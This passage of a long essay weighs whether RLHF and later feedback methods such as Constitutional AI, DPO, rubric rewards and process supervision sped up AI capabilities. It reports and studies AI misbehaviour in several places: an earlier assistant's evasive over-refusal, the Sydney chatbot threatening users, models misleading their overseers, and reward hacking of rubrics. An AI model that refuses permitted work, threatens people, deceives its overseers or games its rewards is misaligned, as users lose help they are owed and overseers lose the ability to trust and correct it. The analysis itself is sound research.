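Besides Anthropic, the obvious counterexample is DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work on RLHF, was one of Sparrow's senior researchers. DeepMind's project is therefore open to Habryka's objection to Anthropic's, that some of the same people were behind it. Google's own chatbot model, LaMDA, did not use RLHF in early 2022.

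Christiano had a different explanation for the lack of rivals. RLHF was not yet commercially important, and he thought others would have developed it once it was. He said he had never believed that RLHF would go undiscovered, and that if companies didn't adopt it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. In earlier conversations, as Habryka recalled them, Christiano had instead argued that if the lack of RLHF were a real obstacle to selling language models, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. If his memory was right, Christiano had underestimated how valuable RLHF was about to become.

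John Schulman, who worked in the same building as the safety researchers who developed RLHF, is the best candidate for someone who would have invented it independently. Patel's introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* credited him with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. He thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

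Habryka's reply shifts the question from whether Schulman would have built RLHF without Christiano to whether the whole safety community could have held it back by agreeing not to work on it. A community-wide boycott would have delayed RLHF for longer than one researcher's absence. Still, OpenAI had the algorithm, the models and customers who wanted their instructions followed, so a delay of a year or two seems plausible, but a much longer one does not.

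### A free chatbot was coming anyway

Several participants in the discussion compared ChatGPT with earlier models. One thought the excitement came mainly from a free, convenient chat interface, and guessed that a mixture of imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much. Another had used text-davinci-002, OpenAI's earlier supervised model, to run small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. The results had been unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed much better at dialogue on the day it came out. A third found the two models' interfaces about equally convenient and mainly noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer.

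These impressions count against the view that ChatGPT succeeded only because of its interface. They are weaker evidence about the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on example conversations, and either kind of training could have made it more coherent.

Habryka's stronger argument was that saying controversial things had been the biggest problem with previous chatbots, and that supervised training could not reliably prevent it. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users got it to post offensive messages. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

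Microsoft was already building a consumer chatbot on a model stronger than ChatGPT's before ChatGPT's release, which supports Christiano's claim that the public would soon have found out what language models could do. Microsoft said that OpenAI had shown it a next-generation model in the summer of 2022, and that this inspired it to explore adding the model to its search engine, Bing. According to the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft was still working on this when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

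It is harder to say when Microsoft would have released its chatbot. The pseudonymous writer Gwern suspected that it was an ordinary project until ChatGPT took off, and that Microsoft then rushed to beat Google. OpenAI was urging Microsoft to go more slowly. If Microsoft had waited until September 2023, the gap after ChatGPT would have been about nine months instead of three and a half, and the results in the last two rows of the table would be about 2.6 times larger.

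### Sydney as a natural experiment

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational search. Microsoft described the model behind it as more powerful than ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot, which often called itself Sydney, insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them.

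Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and that Sydney was a GPT-4 model hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. Microsoft had little time to build the complicated infrastructure that RLHF needs. Sydney's mistakes also got worse as a conversation went on, whereas ChatGPT tended to recover. When Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering for responsible AI, described the safety work on the model in some detail, she mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and classifiers, but not a reward model or reinforcement learning.

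If Gwern was right, Sydney was a strong model released to the public with imitation training alone, which was close to the experiment Christiano and Habryka needed. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Gwern guessed correctly which model Bing used. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Gwern took this as confirmation of his whole theory, but Microsoft did not say in the announcement how the model had been trained.

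The evidence on training is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 without training it further. That fits the theory, although the Journal did not say what kind of training was missing. At the start of March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that the chatbot's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using RLHF about three weeks after the launch, but Parakhin did not say whether it had done so earlier.

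Later in 2023, a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg said that Microsoft had used RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4. Gwern acknowledged that this contradicted his theory. He suspected that Duhigg's sources had confused repairs made after the launch with preparations made before it, but allowed that Microsoft might have done RLHF so badly that nobody noticed. Sydney probably had little or no effective RLHF when it launched, but nobody has established that it had none.

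Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways that could explain its behaviour. It could search the web, where it found articles and posts about its own worst conversations. Parakhin said that in long conversations a labelling fault confused the model about who had said what, so if someone was arguing, it would probably continue the argument. According to the notes for a later interview with him on the technology podcast Latent Space, he had deliberately shaped Sydney's personality. If Microsoft wanted a chatbot with a strong personality, some of the strangeness came from a product decision, and a different training method might not have removed it.

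The name Sydney also predated the launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to those users saw in February. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*, Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia before its wider release. Parakhin said the first version ran on an older model of Microsoft's own, but the Indian news site Madhyamam reports that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 in Bing in India, after first denying it. It is unclear which model wrote the replies. If it was the older one, Sydney's hostility began before GPT-4 was involved, and a missing stage in GPT-4's training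 can't fully explain it.

Microsoft's later changes to the product support Habryka in one respect. The company was using RLHF within weeks, as he had predicted. It also limited conversations to as few as five turns, a crude fix that made the product less useful. A large company evidently wants something like RLHF before it lets the public talk at length to a strong model.

But Sydney was still viable. Microsoft never withdrew the chatbot, and it opened access to more people in March. Sydney also attracted a huge amount of attention despite its faults. Habryka's estimate was about investment and competition, and a badly behaved chatbot can prompt both. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT without RLHF and it had acted like Sydney, the company might have suffered for it, but Google would still have had reason to worry.

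### The race in hindsight

Microsoft had invested $3 billion in OpenAI before ChatGPT was released ($1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Fortune (2023)). It announced billions more in January 2023. ChatGPT may have influenced that deal, but so may GPT-4, which Microsoft had been using for months by then. Microsoft also wanted to challenge Google in search before it knew that ChatGPT would be a success, so ChatGPT probably affected the timing of that challenge more than the decision to make it.

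Microsoft was also willing to take risks early on. Madhyamam reports that the Indian test of GPT-4 bypassed a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. This suggests that some of the haste people later blamed on ChatGPT began before its release.

ChatGPT had a clearer effect on Google. On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and a day before Microsoft's event, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The online history Neuron Makers describes Bard as an answer to ChatGPT and says it was no accident that the two launches came so close together. Google built Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a model it had been holding back, so it could respond without a scientific advance. ChatGPT therefore affected what Google deployed first, and affected capabilities later, through the money and staff Google put into catching up.

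Habryka worried about this more than about the $10 billion. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and that regulation would be much harder with both of them committed to AI. One participant suggested that regulation could instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, and because a series of startling products might make the public keener on regulation. An estimate based only on investment doesn't include either effect.

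Habryka's $10 billion looks reasonable, perhaps even low, given the investment figures. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 put private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, at about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly. Some of the money for generative AI had probably moved from other kinds of AI, so the increase overstates how much new money came in. That shift would still support Habryka's multiplier, because he had argued that ChatGPT would draw money towards general AI.

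OpenAI's valuation also rose more than Christiano had expected. In January 2023 he thought it unlikely that the reception of ChatGPT had added even $10 billion. In February 2024 the New York Times reported that a share sale valued the company at $80 billion, about three times its value less than ten months earlier. That is a rise of more than $50 billion, although GPT-4, released shortly before that period, must have caused part of it.

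None of these figures separates the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of ChatGPT, and within four months investors were responding to GPT-4 as well. To measure RLHF's share, OpenAI would have had to offer the same free chatbot in two versions, one trained only by imitation, and compare how many people kept using each. No company has published such a test from the time of ChatGPT's launch. The best substitutes are the opinions of people who worked on these models, and most of those opinions put RLHF's share well below Habryka's figure of one half.

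### What the research gained in return

Christiano argued that RLHF research did more good than it did harm by speeding up AI capabilities. He thought it was hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone had solved the basic ones. Few people would listen to the complaint that RLHF won't fix some future problem if nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AIs, also need a way to learn from human judgments that are expensive to collect. He also thought that researchers who avoided everything useful would never learn to put their ideas into practice.

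He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them, which might work but is a harmful way to do it.

Some critics objected to RLHF for reasons other than speed. One objection was that it hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without RLHF. They could also deliberately use a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, which would produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer. Another objection was that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but he was unsure and wanted experiments. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed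 would disappear if training on human judgments could never work for powerful AI, but he did not think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

One commenter used Christiano's own argument about replacement against him. If others would soon have developed RLHF, the commenter wrote, then Christiano's work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science. That is true, but the commenter had a point, because the sooner others would have developed RLHF, the less Christiano's work accelerated AI and the smaller the head start it gave to safety research.

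Christiano said that head start was less valuable than he had hoped, because most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas suited to small models. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

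In his footnote, he also said he did not think that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week did major harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk took place in a week of 2018. This makes sense if everything after ChatGPT happened at the same pace, only earlier, because the lost week then comes out of the quiet period before the awakening. But if Habryka was right that ChatGPT also made the race faster, some of the lost time comes out of the years after 2022, when many more people were working on safety and had much stronger models to study.

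## Cheaper feedback: AI raters, direct preference training and rubrics

RLHF took little computation but a lot of human judgment. A company that wanted its assistant to behave differently had to write new instructions for its contractors, wait for tens of thousands of new comparisons and train again. Anthropic used a model for part of the rating in 2022, a group at Stanford removed the need for a separate reward model in 2023, and by 2025 several companies were scoring answers against written checklists. Only Anthropic's method clearly began as safety research, so we can't credit safety research with all the gains that followed.

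### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, since people may be unable to check everything that a very capable model does. More immediately, they wanted an assistant that was less evasive than Anthropic's earlier one. Crowdworkers had rewarded that assistant for evading harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The team also wanted to change a model's objectives without collecting new human labels each time, which any product team would want too.

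The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a request meant to draw out bad behaviour, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They ask it to critique its own answer for anything harmful or illegal, and it replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the hacking. Each critique and rewrite request is worded according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random, which together form the "constitution". The team made four revisions for each of 182,831 requests, about three quarters of them written by a model, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite worked nearly as well as asking for a critique first.

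In the next stage, a model replaces the human raters for harmlessness. The fine-tuned assistant writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model reads both and chooses A or B according to a principle, such as picking the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Its probabilities for the two letters, scaled to add up to 100%, become the label. If it gives A 60% and B 20%, for example, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learns from these labels. People still supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, while the AI rater supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, or 57% of the total.

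Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback, and they were almost never evasive. Having the AI rater write out its reasoning before rating made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Too much training made the assistant preachy, and it would tell people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

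The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this final test to prefer an explanation to an evasion, but the workers whose labels trained the older assistant had no such instruction. New labels collected under that instruction might have closed some of the gap. But Anthropic got the change it wanted by writing a page of principles instead of commissioning those labels. The change also lowered an alignment tax, because making the earlier assistant harmless had made it much less helpful. An assistant that explains its objection and keeps talking is also easier to sell than one that stops engaging.

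### What AI raters saved

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested how well AI labels would do if they replaced human ones on every kind of task, which Bai and colleagues had not done the year before. They trained the same small model on human labels and on labels from a larger model, and compared both versions with one that had only learned by imitation. For summaries, people preferred the human-feedback version to the imitation-only model 73% of the time and the AI-feedback version 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of answers judged harmless against 76% for human feedback. The AI rater tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the team showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

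Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. If that ratio had applied to Anthropic's experiment, and every comparison took people the same effort, the AI rater would have cut the labelling bill by about half. Using it to judge helpfulness as well would have cut the bill by 90%.

The team also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the imitator's 74% of the time, although the rater was also a small model. For dialogue, the rater and the model being trained started out as the same model.

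Google's experiment also benefited from data produced by safety research. The human comparisons of summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, and the dialogues came from a collection that Anthropic had released. Neither company had to share its data, and without it Google would have needed to pay for its own.

Cheap AI labels also opened this work to people who could not afford human labels. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human data eventually. It describes human data as noisy but low in bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that an AI rater repeats in every label.

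DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, provides the best documented case of adoption. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that programs could check some mathematics and coding answers, but that writing such checks for more general tasks was impractical. For those tasks DeepSeek used what it called "the constitutional AI approach", citing Bai and colleagues, with the model's own votes as feedback. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0. Pooling six of its votes raised the score to 89.6, slightly above the best Claude and GPT-4o models in the comparison. DeepSeek credited the method with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but gave no separate figure for it. It said it hoped such methods would "consistently advance the model capabilities in general scenarios". This is a clear case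 of spillover, because a rival used a method from a safety paper to improve its own model.

### Direct preference optimisation

The Stanford method needs only a few lines of algebra, starting from RLHF's ideal solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the equation round to express the score in terms of the model:

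*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

The predicted chance that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)) − β log(π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)))

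This formula uses only probabilities from the language model and its starting copy. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on existing comparisons, much as in imitation training, without fitting a reward model or having the language model write new answers during training.

In the earlier example of the landlord's letter, with β at 0.2, the contractor compares the two summaries and prefers A. At the start both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that she prefers A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the predicted chance rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56. To raise the chance to 73%, training has to make A about 150 times more likely relative to B than it was at the start. RLHF's ideal solution requires the same change when A scores 1.0 higher than B, because both methods have the same target.

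Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) matched or beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training. Both matter most to developers without a large company's engineers. DPO soon spread among open-weight chat models. Mistral used it for the chat version of Mixtral in December 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024.

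It seems fair to credit safety research with starting this line of work, but not with reducing the computation it requires. Rafailov and colleagues simplified a procedure that OpenAI's safety researchers had made work on language models. They mentioned AI systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", but they set out to fix RLHF because it was complicated, unstable and computationally demanding. They took the closed-form solution from earlier work on reinforcement learning, much of it unrelated to safety.

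Their paper appeared six months after ChatGPT, which suggests that once preference training was commercially important, capable people with no particular safety aim quickly began improving it. This supports Christiano's view that others would have developed RLHF when they needed it. It also means that any improvement a safety team made to preference training after 2022 probably came only shortly before someone else would have made it.

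### An assistant's character

Written principles can also give an assistant a personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained 11 personas into three small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The researchers wrote a constitution for each persona by hand, had models generate pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation, then fine-tuned each model on introspective text it had generated. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so a company doesn't need a frontier laboratory's budget to give an assistant a distinctive manner.

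Anthropic had used a similar method, called character training, in its commercial models since Claude 3 in 2024. It gave Claude a list of traits and had it rank its own answers by how well they fitted those traits. This is a variant of Constitutional AI that needs no human ratings. Anthropic said that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and that character training might be part of the reason, although engagement had not been the main aim. If so, a method with a safety purpose made the product more attractive without making it more capable.

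But product teams wanted chatbots with personalities anyway. Microsoft wanted one for Sydney before Anthropic had released a chatbot. Constitutional AI gave companies a cheaper and more predictable way to get the character they intended, and Microsoft could have used it.

### Turning a checklist into a score

An AI rater that only has to say which answer is better may be swayed by length or polish. A rubric splits the judgment into criteria that the rater can check separately, as an examiner does with a marking scheme. At the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and a judge model sets *c*ⱼ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't:

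score = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the smaller dose), three important ones, one optional one, and one "pitfall" about the risk of overcorrection. In the experiments, each essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the right patient data but recommends the full dose at once would meet one essential and one important criterion and score 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion would score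 0.94. Partial credit helps training because a model that rarely gets everything right can still learn which of its attempts was better, but it also gives some credit to a dangerous answer.

OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 questions in each field. The team then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline used the same judge to rate answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with this baseline, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on a difficult multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric, which worked better than adding up fixed weights.

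A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training, helps to show where the gain came from:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

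Compared with a plain rating, giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, giving it rubrics without a reference added 8.1, and giving it both added 12. The AI-written rubrics were about as good as the doctors', so experts' time may be better spent writing reference answers than rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench test, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

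Later results are mixed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on modest amounts of expert-written criteria produced substantial gains, which carried over to other tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-Preview, a rubric-trained model, was better than its base model on several open-ended tests but worse at following precise instructions. Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving a better answer, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is one of several attempts to address this form of reward hacking.

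### Rubrics in production models

More than one group developed rubric training. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which appeared three months before the Scale AI paper, describes a judge model that states criteria and weights for each request before scoring the answers. DeepSeek then used the idea in its main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a judge model with separate rubrics for each prompt scored general tasks, while rule-based checks scored reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek rated V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, so V3.2 was a near-frontier model.

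*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops conventional reward models. The model that writes the answers also judges them using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek objected to standard RLHF because it needs extensive human annotation, and reported better results with only a small, varied set of human labels.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, similarly trained its Kimi K2 model partly by having it critique its own answers against rubrics. It did so because many useful tasks, such as writing a research report, have no answer that a program can check. Rubrics can also help when a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that marking only the final answer gives a model no information about the quality of its reasoning.

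### Would developers have done this anyway?

Before AI raters, InstructGPT had used reinforcement learning on subjective tasks, learning from human rankings of open-ended answers. AI raters made such training affordable on a much larger scale, and practical for work like clinical advice or long reports, where each human judgment takes up an expert's time.

There is strong evidence that the idea of AI feedback came from safety research. Lee and colleagues called Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper the first effort to explore it, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions the approach by name. The evidence is weaker for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues don't cite Constitutional AI, and they present rubrics as an extension of automatically checked rewards and of the marking schemes in benchmarks like HealthBench. They do, however, list a method that breaks a constitution into questions as a parallel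 effort. They also found that a separate rubric for each prompt worked better than one generic checklist, which is closer to what a constitution is.

Cost would have pushed developers the same way, since any money saved on raters could go to more training. The main requirement was a model that could judge answers. Bai and colleagues tested this ability on 438 pairs of answers and found that larger models were better at it. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on human labels. So the method became practical once models were good enough, which happened at several companies at about the same time. Because AI raters were cheap, developers were also using them to evaluate their models, and it is a small step from collecting a model's judgments to using them as rewards.

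Google's comparison came nine months after Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, and its stated motive was the expense of human labels. It built on Anthropic's work, so it doesn't prove that Google would have developed the method alone, but a delay of more than about a year without Anthropic's paper seems unlikely. DeepSeek-V3 came out two years after Constitutional AI, so DeepSeek could have learned the method from a later paper and still used it in time for V3. The acceleration was probably greatest at Anthropic, which had the method before anyone else and began selling Claude in March 2023.

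## Checking each step: process supervision, verifiers and reasoning models

Most mathematics problems have an answer key, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because two mistakes can cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it treats such a solution the same as one with sound reasoning. Process supervision instead rewards each correct step.

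Safety researchers favoured process supervision before anyone had shown that it improved test scores. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from the nonprofit research group Ought, argued for it out of concern that rewarding results alone would encourage reward hacking. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics. The models got about the same share of final answers right, though process supervision needed less data and led to fewer correct answers with faulty reasoning.

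### Eight hundred thousand labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-4 before RLHF and trained it to write solutions with one step on each line. The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. Labellers marked the steps in each solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released it as PRM800K.

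These labels were expensive. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) said the company ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work like a teaching assistant's for slightly better pay. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed the students wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since the model must have been wrong about at least one step in each. A smaller experiment suggested that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

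The process reward model was another copy of GPT-4, trained to predict the label after each step. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so one step that is probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score. One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Suppose one solution calls the numerator *x*, writes *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, gets 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and concludes that *x* is 14. If the reward model gives these four steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, the solution scores 0.92. Another solution forgets to double the 7, gets 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and concludes that *x* is 7. If the reward model rates the first two steps as before but gives the faulty third step a probability of 0.10 and the last step 0.90, this solution scores 0.09.

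To test the reward model, the team had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems left out of the training data, and counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer. They compared this with the results from a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct, and from a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The team also tested all three methods on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question.

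| How the answer was chosen | MATH problems | Recent exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them wasn't quite fair. The team then trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision at every amount of data. The outcome-trained models also improved when their labels came from the large model instead of a program that checked only final answers. Part of process supervision's advantage therefore came from catching solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the rest probably came from showing where a solution went wrong.

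### A negative alignment tax?

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that process supervision is good for safety because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse and can follow. Since the method also gave better results, OpenAI claimed a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

But the experiment measured only how many answers were correct, not whether process supervision made a model more honest, easier to oversee or less likely to exploit its reward. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on either kind of reward. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so GPT-4 reasoned the same way in both conditions. The safety argument is about how training on step rewards changes a model's reasoning, and they left that question for later. DeepMind's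 smaller study is better evidence for a safety benefit because it examined faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

The alignment tax was also negative only when measured by performance. Process supervision required hundreds of thousands of judgments from people with advanced training, whereas a program can check final answers almost for free. A developer choosing between the two would have to count the cost of those judgments.

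It is also doubtful that this was safety research. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, was one of the ten authors, but the project belonged to a team called MathGen. Lightman described its core question as how to amplify what language models had learned about mathematics and reasoning. Near the end of his talk, he mentioned alignment as another reason to find the results exciting. The project looks more like capabilities research that safety researchers joined than safety research that also advanced capabilities, although the idea of supervising steps drew on both fields.

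### From MathGen to o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. These models write out their working in a long chain of thought before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. If step rewards made o1 possible, process supervision would be one of the most consequential ideas in this history.

The two projects shared people. OpenAI lists 21 foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research. Four of them, including Lightman and Sutskever, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and another four appear in its acknowledgements for feedback or for help with its training data. One of these, Francis Song, had also worked on DeepMind's study. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reported in 2025 that the MathGen team was considered instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Lightman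 told the reporter that the team had been trying to make models better at mathematical reasoning, "which at the time they weren't very good at".

The two projects also shared the idea that a language model can do more mathematics than its first answer shows, and that using more computation on each problem can bring out this ability. Lightman pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 could learn to recognise mistakes that it still made in its own solutions. He said it was an open question how to use this to train a model that reasons better to begin with, and o1 was one way to do so.

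None of this shows that o1's training rewarded individual steps. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, but it did not say what it rewarded. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an Interconnects newsletter article from around the time of the release, that o1 was a language model and a process reward model in one, which wrote several candidates for each step and rated them. His evidence included sample reasoning published by OpenAI, in which the model checked whether something was right and then changed direction. Lambert thought this would be odd for a model that just wrote one word after another, but he acknowledged that some of his account was uncertain. Four months after o1's release, DeepSeek produced the same checking and changing of direction without rewarding individual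 steps.

### DeepSeek-R1: rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek built on the pretrained version of its V3 model. The first, R1-Zero, is the cleaner experiment. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and asked it to write its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to using the tags correctly and to getting the right answer, which a program checked by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running tests. DeepSeek did not reward the content of the reasoning, and it did not show the model any human examples of reasoning first.

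The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024 as a simpler version of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model in training, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. That prediction is particularly hard for long reasoning, because the model may later throw out what it has written so far. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

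*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, std is the standard deviation, and *A*ᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For each answer it maximises

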